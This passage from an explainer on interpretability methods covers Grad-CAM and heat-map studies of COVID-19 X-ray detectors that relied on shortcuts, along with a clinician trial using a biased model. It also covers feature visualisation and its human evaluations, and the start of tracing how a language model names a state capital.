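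The −3 in the top right is evidence against the class. Grad-CAM discards it because the map is meant to show only what supports the class. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

Averaging the gradients also loses information. Suppose stronger activity in a channel would raise the score if it occurred in the left half of the picture and lower it equally if it occurred in the right half. The channel's weight is then zero, so the channel adds nothing to the map, although its activity in either half affects the score.

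Grad-CAM distinguishes between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it marks the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", while the two guided backpropagation maps are nearly identical. Grad-CAM also passed the randomisation test. Its main weakness is that the maps are coarse. In two older networks, VGG and AlexNet, the last convolutional grid has only 14×14 positions. Saporta and colleagues point out that an X-ray usually has about 2,000×2,000 pixels, so each position in such a grid covers a square about 143 pixels wide. Enlarging the map smoothly hides the grid but adds no detail.

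### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that several of these teams had taken all their COVID-19 images from one kind of source and all their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers built two datasets to test whether networks use such differences. The first imitates the published datasets.

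| | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one American hospital | 408 from figures in scientific papers and from websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from both. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports the results as AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks trained on Dataset I scored 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on Dataset II, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on Dataset II fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on Dataset I. Scores dropped for all ten network designs they tried, including three that other groups had designed to detect COVID-19.

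The drop could occur even if a network had learned real signs of disease, because those signs are probably unusually clear in X-rays printed in papers and fainter in ordinary patients. The team tested this by counting an X-ray in the Spanish data as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

DeGrave and colleagues made their heat maps with Expected Gradients, the version of integrated gradients that uses many baselines. Their baselines were X-rays without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. They also often highlighted laterality markers, the small labels that show left and right, and arrows that authors had drawn on published images. Other maps highlighted the edges of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19. In one patient with the disease, the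 map highlighted only the diaphragm.

The team then generated counterfactual images, which show how an input would have to differ to get a different answer. They trained a CycleGAN, in which one network converts COVID-19-negative X-rays to resemble positive ones and another does the reverse. Two more networks are trained to tell converted images from real ones, which forces the converters to change whatever distinguishes the two groups. Converting an image and then converting it back must also restore the original, which keeps each converted image close to its source.

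The converters made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. But they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. Because the CycleGAN doesn't use the COVID-19 detector, these changes show how the two groups of images differ, but not which differences the detector uses. The team therefore ran the detectors on the converted images. The detectors reliably gave the opposite diagnosis, so the changes together were enough to reverse it, but this result doesn't show which of them mattered.

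The team answered that by editing single features. They swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the X-ray without the disease, the log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the network's estimated probability from about one in a million to about 50%. In the X-ray with the disease, the probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the network must have used other evidence in that image. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the published p-values, no patch lowered the score of the X-ray with COVID-19 as much as the marker did, and only four raised the score of the other X-ray by more. The team repeated the swaps on a random sample of X-rays and reached the same conclusion.

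The shoulders tend to reach the top border in the COVID-19 images. A further edit tested the effect of this position by moving the shoulders of a patient without the disease up to the corners. The estimated odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold, but the estimated probability stayed below 1%.

When the team cropped the X-rays to the central 75% to cut off the markers and trained new networks, accuracy at outside hospitals did not improve. DeGrave suggests that the networks relied on the many other cues instead. Training on a better dataset helped more. This third dataset took both kinds of X-ray from the same hospitals over the same period. Although it had only about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II, networks trained on it scored 0.80 on Dataset I instead of 0.70. Their heat maps showed more weight on the lungs, but still some on the shortcuts.

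Some of the teams whose work DeGrave and colleagues imitated had also checked their detectors with heat maps, most often Grad-CAM. They published maps for one to three X-rays and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave suspects that at least one of these networks, COVID-Net, had learned shortcuts anyway, because when his team retrained the same design, it lost much of its accuracy on outside data. A few maps that mark the lungs are weak evidence that a network is sound, because its maps for other X-rays might mark the corners.

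Heat maps are also bad at revealing shortcuts that cover the whole picture. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks trained to detect particular shortcuts in a dataset. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A heat map could at most mark a region where the sharpness had affected the output, and a doctor who saw the lungs highlighted would reasonably think of disease.

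### Comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues measured how well heat maps locate disease when the network's diagnosis is correct. They used CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. For each pairing of method and network design, they trained 30 networks and combined them. The maps covered ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes.

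Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide the reference. A separate group of radiologists also drew outlines, which showed how closely one expert matches another. The team turned each heat map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold, and used two measures of agreement:

- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. If two outlines of 100 pixels each share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33.
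- The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's single highest pixel lies inside the reference outline. The radiologists likewise chose a single point.

Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network design generally did best, but on average it did worse than the radiologists. Its IoU was about a quarter lower and its hit rate 29.4% lower in the preprint. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).

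The radiologists had one advantage in the comparison, because the team told them which findings were present. Their outlines still often differed from the reference. Their highest average IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. Their hit rate, a less strict measure, was above 0.9 for four findings.

Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and on those with long or irregular shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid. For support devices, the network's AUROC was 0.969, but the map's IoU was only 0.163 and its hit rate was 0.357. A thin tube can easily lie to one side of the brightest point in a square 143 pixels wide, so a miss does not prove that the network ignored the tube. When a finding appeared in several places, the map often merged those places into one large area.

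The maps agreed better with the reference when the network was more confident, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.285 across all ten findings). Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use for confident positive predictions. But a detector that relies on a shortcut can also be very confident, as the 99.995% estimate in the COVID-19 experiment shows.

### When the map and the outline disagree

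An accurate map can have poor overlap because the network relies on the wrong evidence, just as a map of a bird photograph can correctly mark the background. Saporta and colleagues imagine two networks that both diagnose perfectly, one using the disease and the other using a confounder. A faithful map of the confounded network scores low, and so does an unfaithful map of the sound one, so someone who has only the score might discard a good network because of a bad map.

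With the COVID-19 detectors, swapping the laterality marker confirmed that the network depended on it. A map that highlighted the marker would therefore be accurate, but it would score low because it would have almost no overlap with a radiologist's outline of the lungs.

A good overlap can mislead too. DeGrave cites studies of networks that were meant to detect a collapsed lung but relied on chest drains. Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing the condition, so the networks were recognising the treatment. A drain runs into the affected side of the chest, so a coarse map centred on it could look plausible. Researchers discovered the problem by analysing subgroups of patients.

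One can instead measure how the highlighted regions affect the network, without using outlines, but the ranking of methods then changes. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports a test on chest X-rays similar to the insertion test, which restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than a random choice of regions (0.683), while a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused by eye, and the paper advises caution with the measure. It used different networks and images from Saporta and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the method whose maps best match a radiologist's outlines need not be the one that best predicts the network's behaviour.

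Saporta and colleagues conclude that heat maps are not yet reliable enough to validate a network's individual clinical decisions. Their data support this, since a doctor who sees a map highlighting the wrong place cannot tell whether the map or the network has failed.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

A heat map in an obviously wrong place might still be useful as a warning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

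Participants first assessed two patients without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Random assignment determined whether participants also saw image-based explanations (226 did and 231 did not). The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

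| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by much more than the standard model raised it. With explanations the loss was 2.3 points smaller, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. According to The Hospitalist, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have.

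The researchers meant the warnings to be easy to notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that looked at low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected participants to see that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

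Explanations could still give some protection, because the upper end of the interval, 7.2 points, would be well over half of the loss. The experiment also leaves open how radiologists would react, because the participants were clinicians who make treatment decisions, with a median age of 34, and they were answering an online survey, not treating patients. Still, the test was about as favourable to explanations as one could design, since they plainly pointed to the wrong part of the X-ray. Clinicians would have much less to notice if the shortcut were inside the lungs.

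*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) examines how AI affects the tests physicians order as well as their diagnoses. Physicians judged 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, first without AI and then with its annotations, and said whether they would order a CT scan. According to the study's subtitle, the effect was "redirecting rather than reducing" the use of CT. Because every participant saw the AI's verdict and its marks on the image together, the study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues separated the two by random assignment.

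### Should medical AI have to explain itself?

*To explain or not to explain?* (2022) sets out several arguments against requiring explanations in software that supports clinical decisions. Clinicians may care more about whether a source of information is trustworthy than about how it reached its answer, so accuracy and proper validation should come first. There is also experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Clinicians may also read an explanation as causal when it describes only a correlation. For instance, a heat map that marks a shadow on the lung does not show that the shadow is causing the patient's symptoms.

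DeGrave and colleagues take the opposite view and call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. They argue that validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the hospital where the model is tested. Patient sex is a likely example. In both of their datasets, COVID-19 was more common among men than women, and networks could learn to identify a patient's sex from X-rays very accurately, even at outside hospitals. A detector that used sex as a cue would keep some of its accuracy on both datasets without detecting the disease. From this and the accuracy lost on outside data, they infer, without measuring it directly, that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

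This is a good argument against relying on accuracy alone, but it supports explanations more as a tool for developers than as a display for doctors. DeGrave's team had thousands of X-rays, an outside dataset, and the ability to edit images and rerun the network, while a clinician has one patient and one map. The map also shows only where the network responded, so a bright area over the lung could reflect cloudiness, contrast or the texture left by image processing. The team found that checking maps across a whole dataset takes a lot of work and may require medical expertise.

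Recent papers are similarly divided. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends using explanations to find bias and errors, for example by comparing the most influential features in correct and incorrect predictions. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that many after-the-fact explanations are unstable and may add uncertainty instead of removing it. A developer can act on both papers' advice by testing whatever a map suggests, as in the horse case.

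Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a network. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free software that screens large X-ray collections and suggests which images a person should review. A simpler check is to average all the X-rays from each source. When DeGrave and colleagues did this for their four sources, the differences in the markers and borders were visible in the averages, without a heat map or a trained network.

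## Synthetic images that show what a unit responds to

A heat map marks an area of an image but doesn't show what the network responded to there. Feature visualisation is meant to show this by generating pictures that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the best-known version in *Feature Visualization* and published a picture for every channel of Inception-V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In this section, "unit" usually means one such channel, and its activation is the average over the channel's grid.

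### Climbing the gradient from random noise

The algorithm is called activation maximisation. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

1. Start with an image x of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read the unit's activation f(x).
3. Compute the gradient of f(x) with respect to every pixel.
4. Move each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
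5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this method generally finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. Different starting images can therefore lead to different pictures.

The target can also be a class, such as "cat". *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising the class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The easiest way to raise the probability of "cat" is often to lower the other classes' scores, which may not produce an image of a cat.

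In this plain form, the algorithm produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit very strongly. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a unit's activation is

f = e + 3c

where e is the strength of an eye-like shape in the image and c is the strength of a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. In photographs, e ranges from 0 to 1 but c never exceeds 0.01, so the activation depends almost entirely on eyes. The gradient is (1, 3), however, so each step adds three times as much checkerboard as eye. The result looks like noise with a trace of an eye in it.

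Real networks do respond strongly to such patterns. Many of their layers shrink the grid by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the cause, but says the rest is not fully understood.

### Three ways to suppress the noise

Jitter means shifting the image by a small random number of pixels before each step. A shift of one pixel swaps the black and white squares of the checkerboard, which turns c into −c, but it hardly affects the eye. Over many random shifts, the gradient in the example averages about (1, 0), so only the eye grows. The published recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

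Frequency penalties reduce the fine patterns directly. One version subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, and another blurs the image a little at each step. Both also discourage genuine edges, which are sharp differences too.

The remaining technique changes the image's coordinates by describing it as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, instead of a list of pixels. It scales each wave so that all of them carry equal energy. Fine waves are weak in photographs, so a step in the new coordinates changes them little. In the example, let one unit of the new coordinate u stand for 0.01 of checkerboard. The activation becomes e + 0.03u. A step that adds 1 to the eye now adds 0.03 to u, or 0.0003 of checkerboard, instead of 3. The recipe also separates the colours, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

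Changing coordinates leaves the maxima in place but alters the path of the ascent, so it can change which local maximum the ascent reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. Their best pictures combined it with the random shifts and rotations, over 2,560 steps.

### How much of the picture comes from the network

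Any penalty contributes something to the picture. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express this mathematically. Maximising the activation s(x) minus a penalty λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(s(x) − λR(x))

The penalty encodes an assumption about what images look like. If the synthetic image is smooth, the unit may respond most strongly to smooth patterns, or the penalty may have removed the detail.

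Stronger assumptions about how an image should look make it harder to tell which parts of the image reflect the unit and which reflect the assumptions. Some methods search only among the images that a generator trained on photographs can produce. Their images look the most realistic, but a face in one of them might come from the generator's training rather than from what the unit responds to.

A partial remedy is to keep the constraints the same and change only the target, so that consistent differences between the pictures must come from the network. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, using a model that predicts human brain activity. Researchers already know what many brain regions respond to, which provides an independent check on the pictures. Bladon and Bent used a version of the 2017 recipe without an image generator,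 and made five pictures for each of seven regions with identical settings.

As neuroscientists would expect, the pictures for the primary visual cortex showed small oriented edges, and those for the fusiform face area showed eyes, noses and mouths. The pictures for a region that responds to buildings and landscapes showed only parallel lines, from which it would be hard to guess the region's role. The face result looks slightly better than it was, because Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five pictures in their main figure with the clearest face their procedure produced.

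Even a recognisable synthetic image isn't a typical example. The best optimised face had a predicted activation of 0.339 in the face area, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a real face.

### Photographs as an alternative

A much simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and show the ones that activate the unit most. These are varied and easy to recognise, and the method can also show photographs that activate the unit only moderately. Their weakness is that they also contain whatever usually appears alongside the feature the unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will show whole dogs. *Feature Visualization* presents this as the main argument for synthetic pictures, which are supposed to separate what causes the activation from what accompanies it.

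A single synthetic picture can also mislead. For one unit, the picture showed eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit most supported this reading, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit's pictures showed cats, foxes and cars, so a unit need not have a single meaning, a problem the next section discusses. The method also does not always produce usable pictures. For example, it failed on the game-playing agent in the section on CoinRun.

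### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit of Inception-V1 very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the first kind. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others.

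| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Without any reference images, people did little better than guessing, so the synthetic pictures contain useful information. Photographs helped more, although the team had included them only as a baseline. With photographs, people were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts in neural networks did no better than others. People scored only slightly higher on units that looked especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

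One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that people mostly want to know how networks treat natural images. But photographs might also raise scores without improving understanding. If all nine references show dogs on grass, a participant can correctly pick the new photograph with a dog in it and still not know whether the unit responds to eyes, fur or grass.

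*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), by largely the same team, then introduced a task that requires this knowledge. The team made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square of 90×90 pixels in each. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Both copies show the same photograph, so recognising the object in it doesn't help. The task tests whether participants can predict the effect of an intervention, so synthetic images should help them if the images isolate what causes the unit to activate.

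The team recruited 50 people online for each kind of reference image, and also scored some simple rules that use no reference images.

| Reference images or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone, partly blurred or mixed with synthetic images | 66% to 67% |
| Rule: choose the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area | 63% |

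Every kind of reference image helped a little, and synthetic images helped no more than the others. Careless participants can't explain the low scores, because the two researchers who led the study took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that synthetic images gave better causal understanding, which contradicts the main argument for making them. Photographs no longer had an advantage either, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from matching the general content of the scene.

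The task is limited because a fixed-size square may cover much more than the feature that matters, and because accuracy tended to rise when the two squares differed more in their effect. Both studies examined a single network and a single visualisation method.

### How the network processes the pictures

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the synthetic images made to show what its units respond to are unrelated to how those units respond to photographs, while barely changing the network's accuracy. Few developers would do this, so the team also examined an unaltered Inception-V1.

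They reasoned that a picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate much the same units on its way to the output as photographs of cats do. For this test they used the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They chose ten classes at random and made ten pictures for each. At every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a picture and for photographs of the same class, and placed it on a scale:

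(picture and photographs of its class − photographs of different classes) / (photographs of the same class − photographs of different classes)

Suppose that at some layer two photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.5, and a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane have a correlation of 0.3. A synthetic cat whose correlation with photographs of cats is 0.32 scores (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the network processes it like another photograph of a cat.

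The scores were close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might fail such a test, so the team recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were still processed much more alike than the synthetic pictures and ImageNet photographs were. This degree of unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, though the synthetic pictures may simply be far stranger than the photographs in either collection.

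The low scores in the early layers matter less than those in the middle. Early layers detect edges and colours, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture of a cat could differ from a photograph in these features. The middle layers are supposed to detect textures and parts of objects, which a picture of a cat should share with real cats. But the check covers only ten classes and last-layer units, whereas the experiments with people mostly concerned units inside the network, so it doesn't show how pictures of those units would score.

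Passing the check would not prove much either. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but could lead readers to think the unit responds to cows.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The team also asked what anyone could learn from a perfect visualisation. They assumed that the user gets the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both values, and then has to predict the activation for a new image.

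Always guessing the midpoint of a unit's activation range gives an error of at most half the range. According to the theorem, no rule based on the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For every unit, there is another with exactly the same visualisation on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some image.

Two functions of a single input between 0 and 1 illustrate the idea:

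f(x) = x
g(x) = x¹⁰

f and g are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is only about 0.11. A unit like f responds to imperfect examples of its pattern, while a unit like g responds strongly only to nearly perfect ones. With higher powers, the largest gap between them approaches the whole range.

Knowing more about the unit helps less than one might expect. The table shows when a user can reliably tell whether a new activation is closer to the highest or lowest value.

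| What the user knows about the function | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No |
| It curves upwards everywhere (convex) | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | Not in general |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes, and the exact value too |

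Two pixels are enough to illustrate the linear case with several inputs. One unit's activation is the brightness of the left pixel, and another's is the darkness of the right pixel. Both units are most active when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and least active when the colours are swapped. If both pixels are white, the first unit is at its maximum and the second at its minimum.

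This example slightly understates what the actual method can do. Gradient ascent does not change a pixel that has no effect on the unit, so images generated from several random starts would show which pixel matters. Geirhos and colleagues also note that a suitable penalty might make linear functions recoverable. The functions x and x¹⁰ would still be indistinguishable, because the ascent ends at 1 for both.

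The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 82% that people achieved with synthetic pictures. The units that training produces may be easier to predict than the worst case, but the user can't know in advance which units these are. How often real units mislead is an open problem. The team found a hint in data on 84 units that people do better on units for which the first steps of the ascent keep nearly the same direction (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change of direction and people's scores). A second measure of straightness, over the whole path, showed no relationship, and the team calls the evidence very preliminary.

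Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They recommend always combining it with other methods, such as real photographs, and advise against relying on it in an audit by a regulator or anyone else who did not train the network.

### Pictures closer to photographs

Newer methods try to make the pictures more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the feature statistics of real images and takes into account which parts of the network are relevant to the target. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the text prompt of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, until the generated image strongly activates the chosen units. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) also uses an image generator and reports higher activations than an earlier method of this kind. But realism doesn't guarantee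 a clear meaning. One unit's pictures clearly showed insects on green plants, while the concept for a unit in a more complex network remained ambiguous.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, produce recognisable pictures without assuming anything about natural images. They replace the gradient with a signal that, as in guided backpropagation, changes what ReLU units pass backwards but leaves the network's outputs the same. A unit whose summed input is slightly below zero passes back part of the signal instead of none, and this part is about half when the sum is near zero. Starting from an ordinary photograph, ten steps were enough to add an ostrich's neck, eyes and beak.

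Unlike the clear maps from guided backpropagation, the ostriches can't be a partial copy of the input, because the original photographs contained none. The replacement gave better averages than the gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks, four procedures and five measures. For the step-by-step version, it reduced infidelity, a measure of how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input, by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5. These measures evaluate attribution, so they don't show whether the pictures help anyone understand a unit.

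Zhou and colleagues steer an image generator directly with the activation, because a text prompt can't express every visual pattern. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural ones, s(x) is its activation and β sets the strength of the steering. Take three kinds of image and β = 2:

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share × exp(2 × activation) | New share |
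|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | about 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 14% |
| Heart shape | about 0.1 | 2 | 5.46 | 86% |
| Noise pattern | 0.000001 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.3% |

Plain activation maximisation would choose the noise, which has the highest activation. EnergyDPS would mostly show heart shapes.

The team tested it on 100 features of DINOv3, a vision network. They obtained the features with a second network, which represents DINOv3's internal activity using a few features from a large learned set. They compared the method with MACO, a form of activation maximisation, and DiffExplainer, which adjusts a text prompt, and tuned all three to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images.

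| Method | Average activation | Automatic image-quality score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 2.92 |

The images are clearly easier to interpret and activate the unit about as strongly, but they take more time and memory to make. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network relies on. A high rating also shows only that people saw a common theme, not that they could predict when the feature would be active. The raters never scored real photographs, the baseline that beat synthetic images in 2020.

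## Tracing how a language model names a state capital

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then the capital of Texas as Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the steps inside the network and presents evidence of both the two-step route and a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

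A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats. The simplest question about an answer is which parts of the prompt it depended on.

### Deleting passages and propagating relevance

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues published in 2024, answers this question by deleting parts of the prompt:

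1. Split the text that the model draws on into passages, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them and record the probability p that the model still gives to its original answer. Repeat this a few dozen times.
3. Fit a linear model, log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where sᵢ is 1 if passage i stayed in and 0 if it was deleted.

The weight wᵢ is the passage's score. An answer usually depends on only a few passages, so a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. The left-hand side is the log odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

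The method resembles LIME and shares its weakness, which is that a linear model can't represent passages that substitute for each other. Suppose two sentences, A and B, both state the answer. This is the best linear fit without the penalty:

| Sentences kept | Actual log odds | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 3 |
| Only A | 2 | 1 |
| Only B | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | −2 | −1 |

Each sentence gets a score of 2. Deleting A alone should therefore lower the log odds by 2, but it has no effect. The scores correctly show that the answer came from these two sentences, but not that either would have been enough.

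Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP in 2024. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (the method from the horse case) to transformers, the architecture of almost all current language models. A transformer's attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, an attention head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted sum of their values.

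The original rule shares relevance among the terms of a sum, but an attention head also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the prompt. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. If a weight of 0.5 times a value of 4 contributes 2, the weight and the value get 1 each. These are also their Shapley values with a baseline of zero. The weight's half then goes back to the tokens that determined it. AttnLRP scores every token in one backward pass, while ContextCite has to run the model dozens of times.

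Many people skip these calculations and treat the attention weights as an explanation. Jain and Wallace objected in 2019 that very different weights could often give a text classifier the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that this doesn't rule out attention as an explanation, since a trained model's weights can't vary independently of the rest of the model. But a large weight doesn't show what information moved or whether later layers used it. In the beer-review experiment, the words that decided the answer got barely more attention than their share of the text would predict.

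In a 2025 evaluation by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, averaging the attention weights was an unreliable way to predict a token's influence. When the team used deletion experiments to learn how much to rely on each head, the weights predicted influence about as well as methods that need many deletions.

For the Dallas prompt, any of these methods could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered to the answer. Both words would matter whether the model reasoned in two steps or had memorised the sentence, so finding out which it did requires examining the model's internal computations.

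### Features in place of neurons

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. Both read from the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token, and add their results to it.

Tracing a computation neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, like the image unit in the previous section whose pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

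Three concepts can share two numbers if each is an arrow in a plane, such as A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer checks for A by multiplying the two numbers by those of A's arrow and adding the results. The sum is 1 if only A is active and −0.5 if only B or only C is, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. The same check works for B and C, although neither number represents a concept by itself. The scheme works only if few concepts are active at once. If A and B are both active, each registers at half strength, and if all three are, they cancel out.

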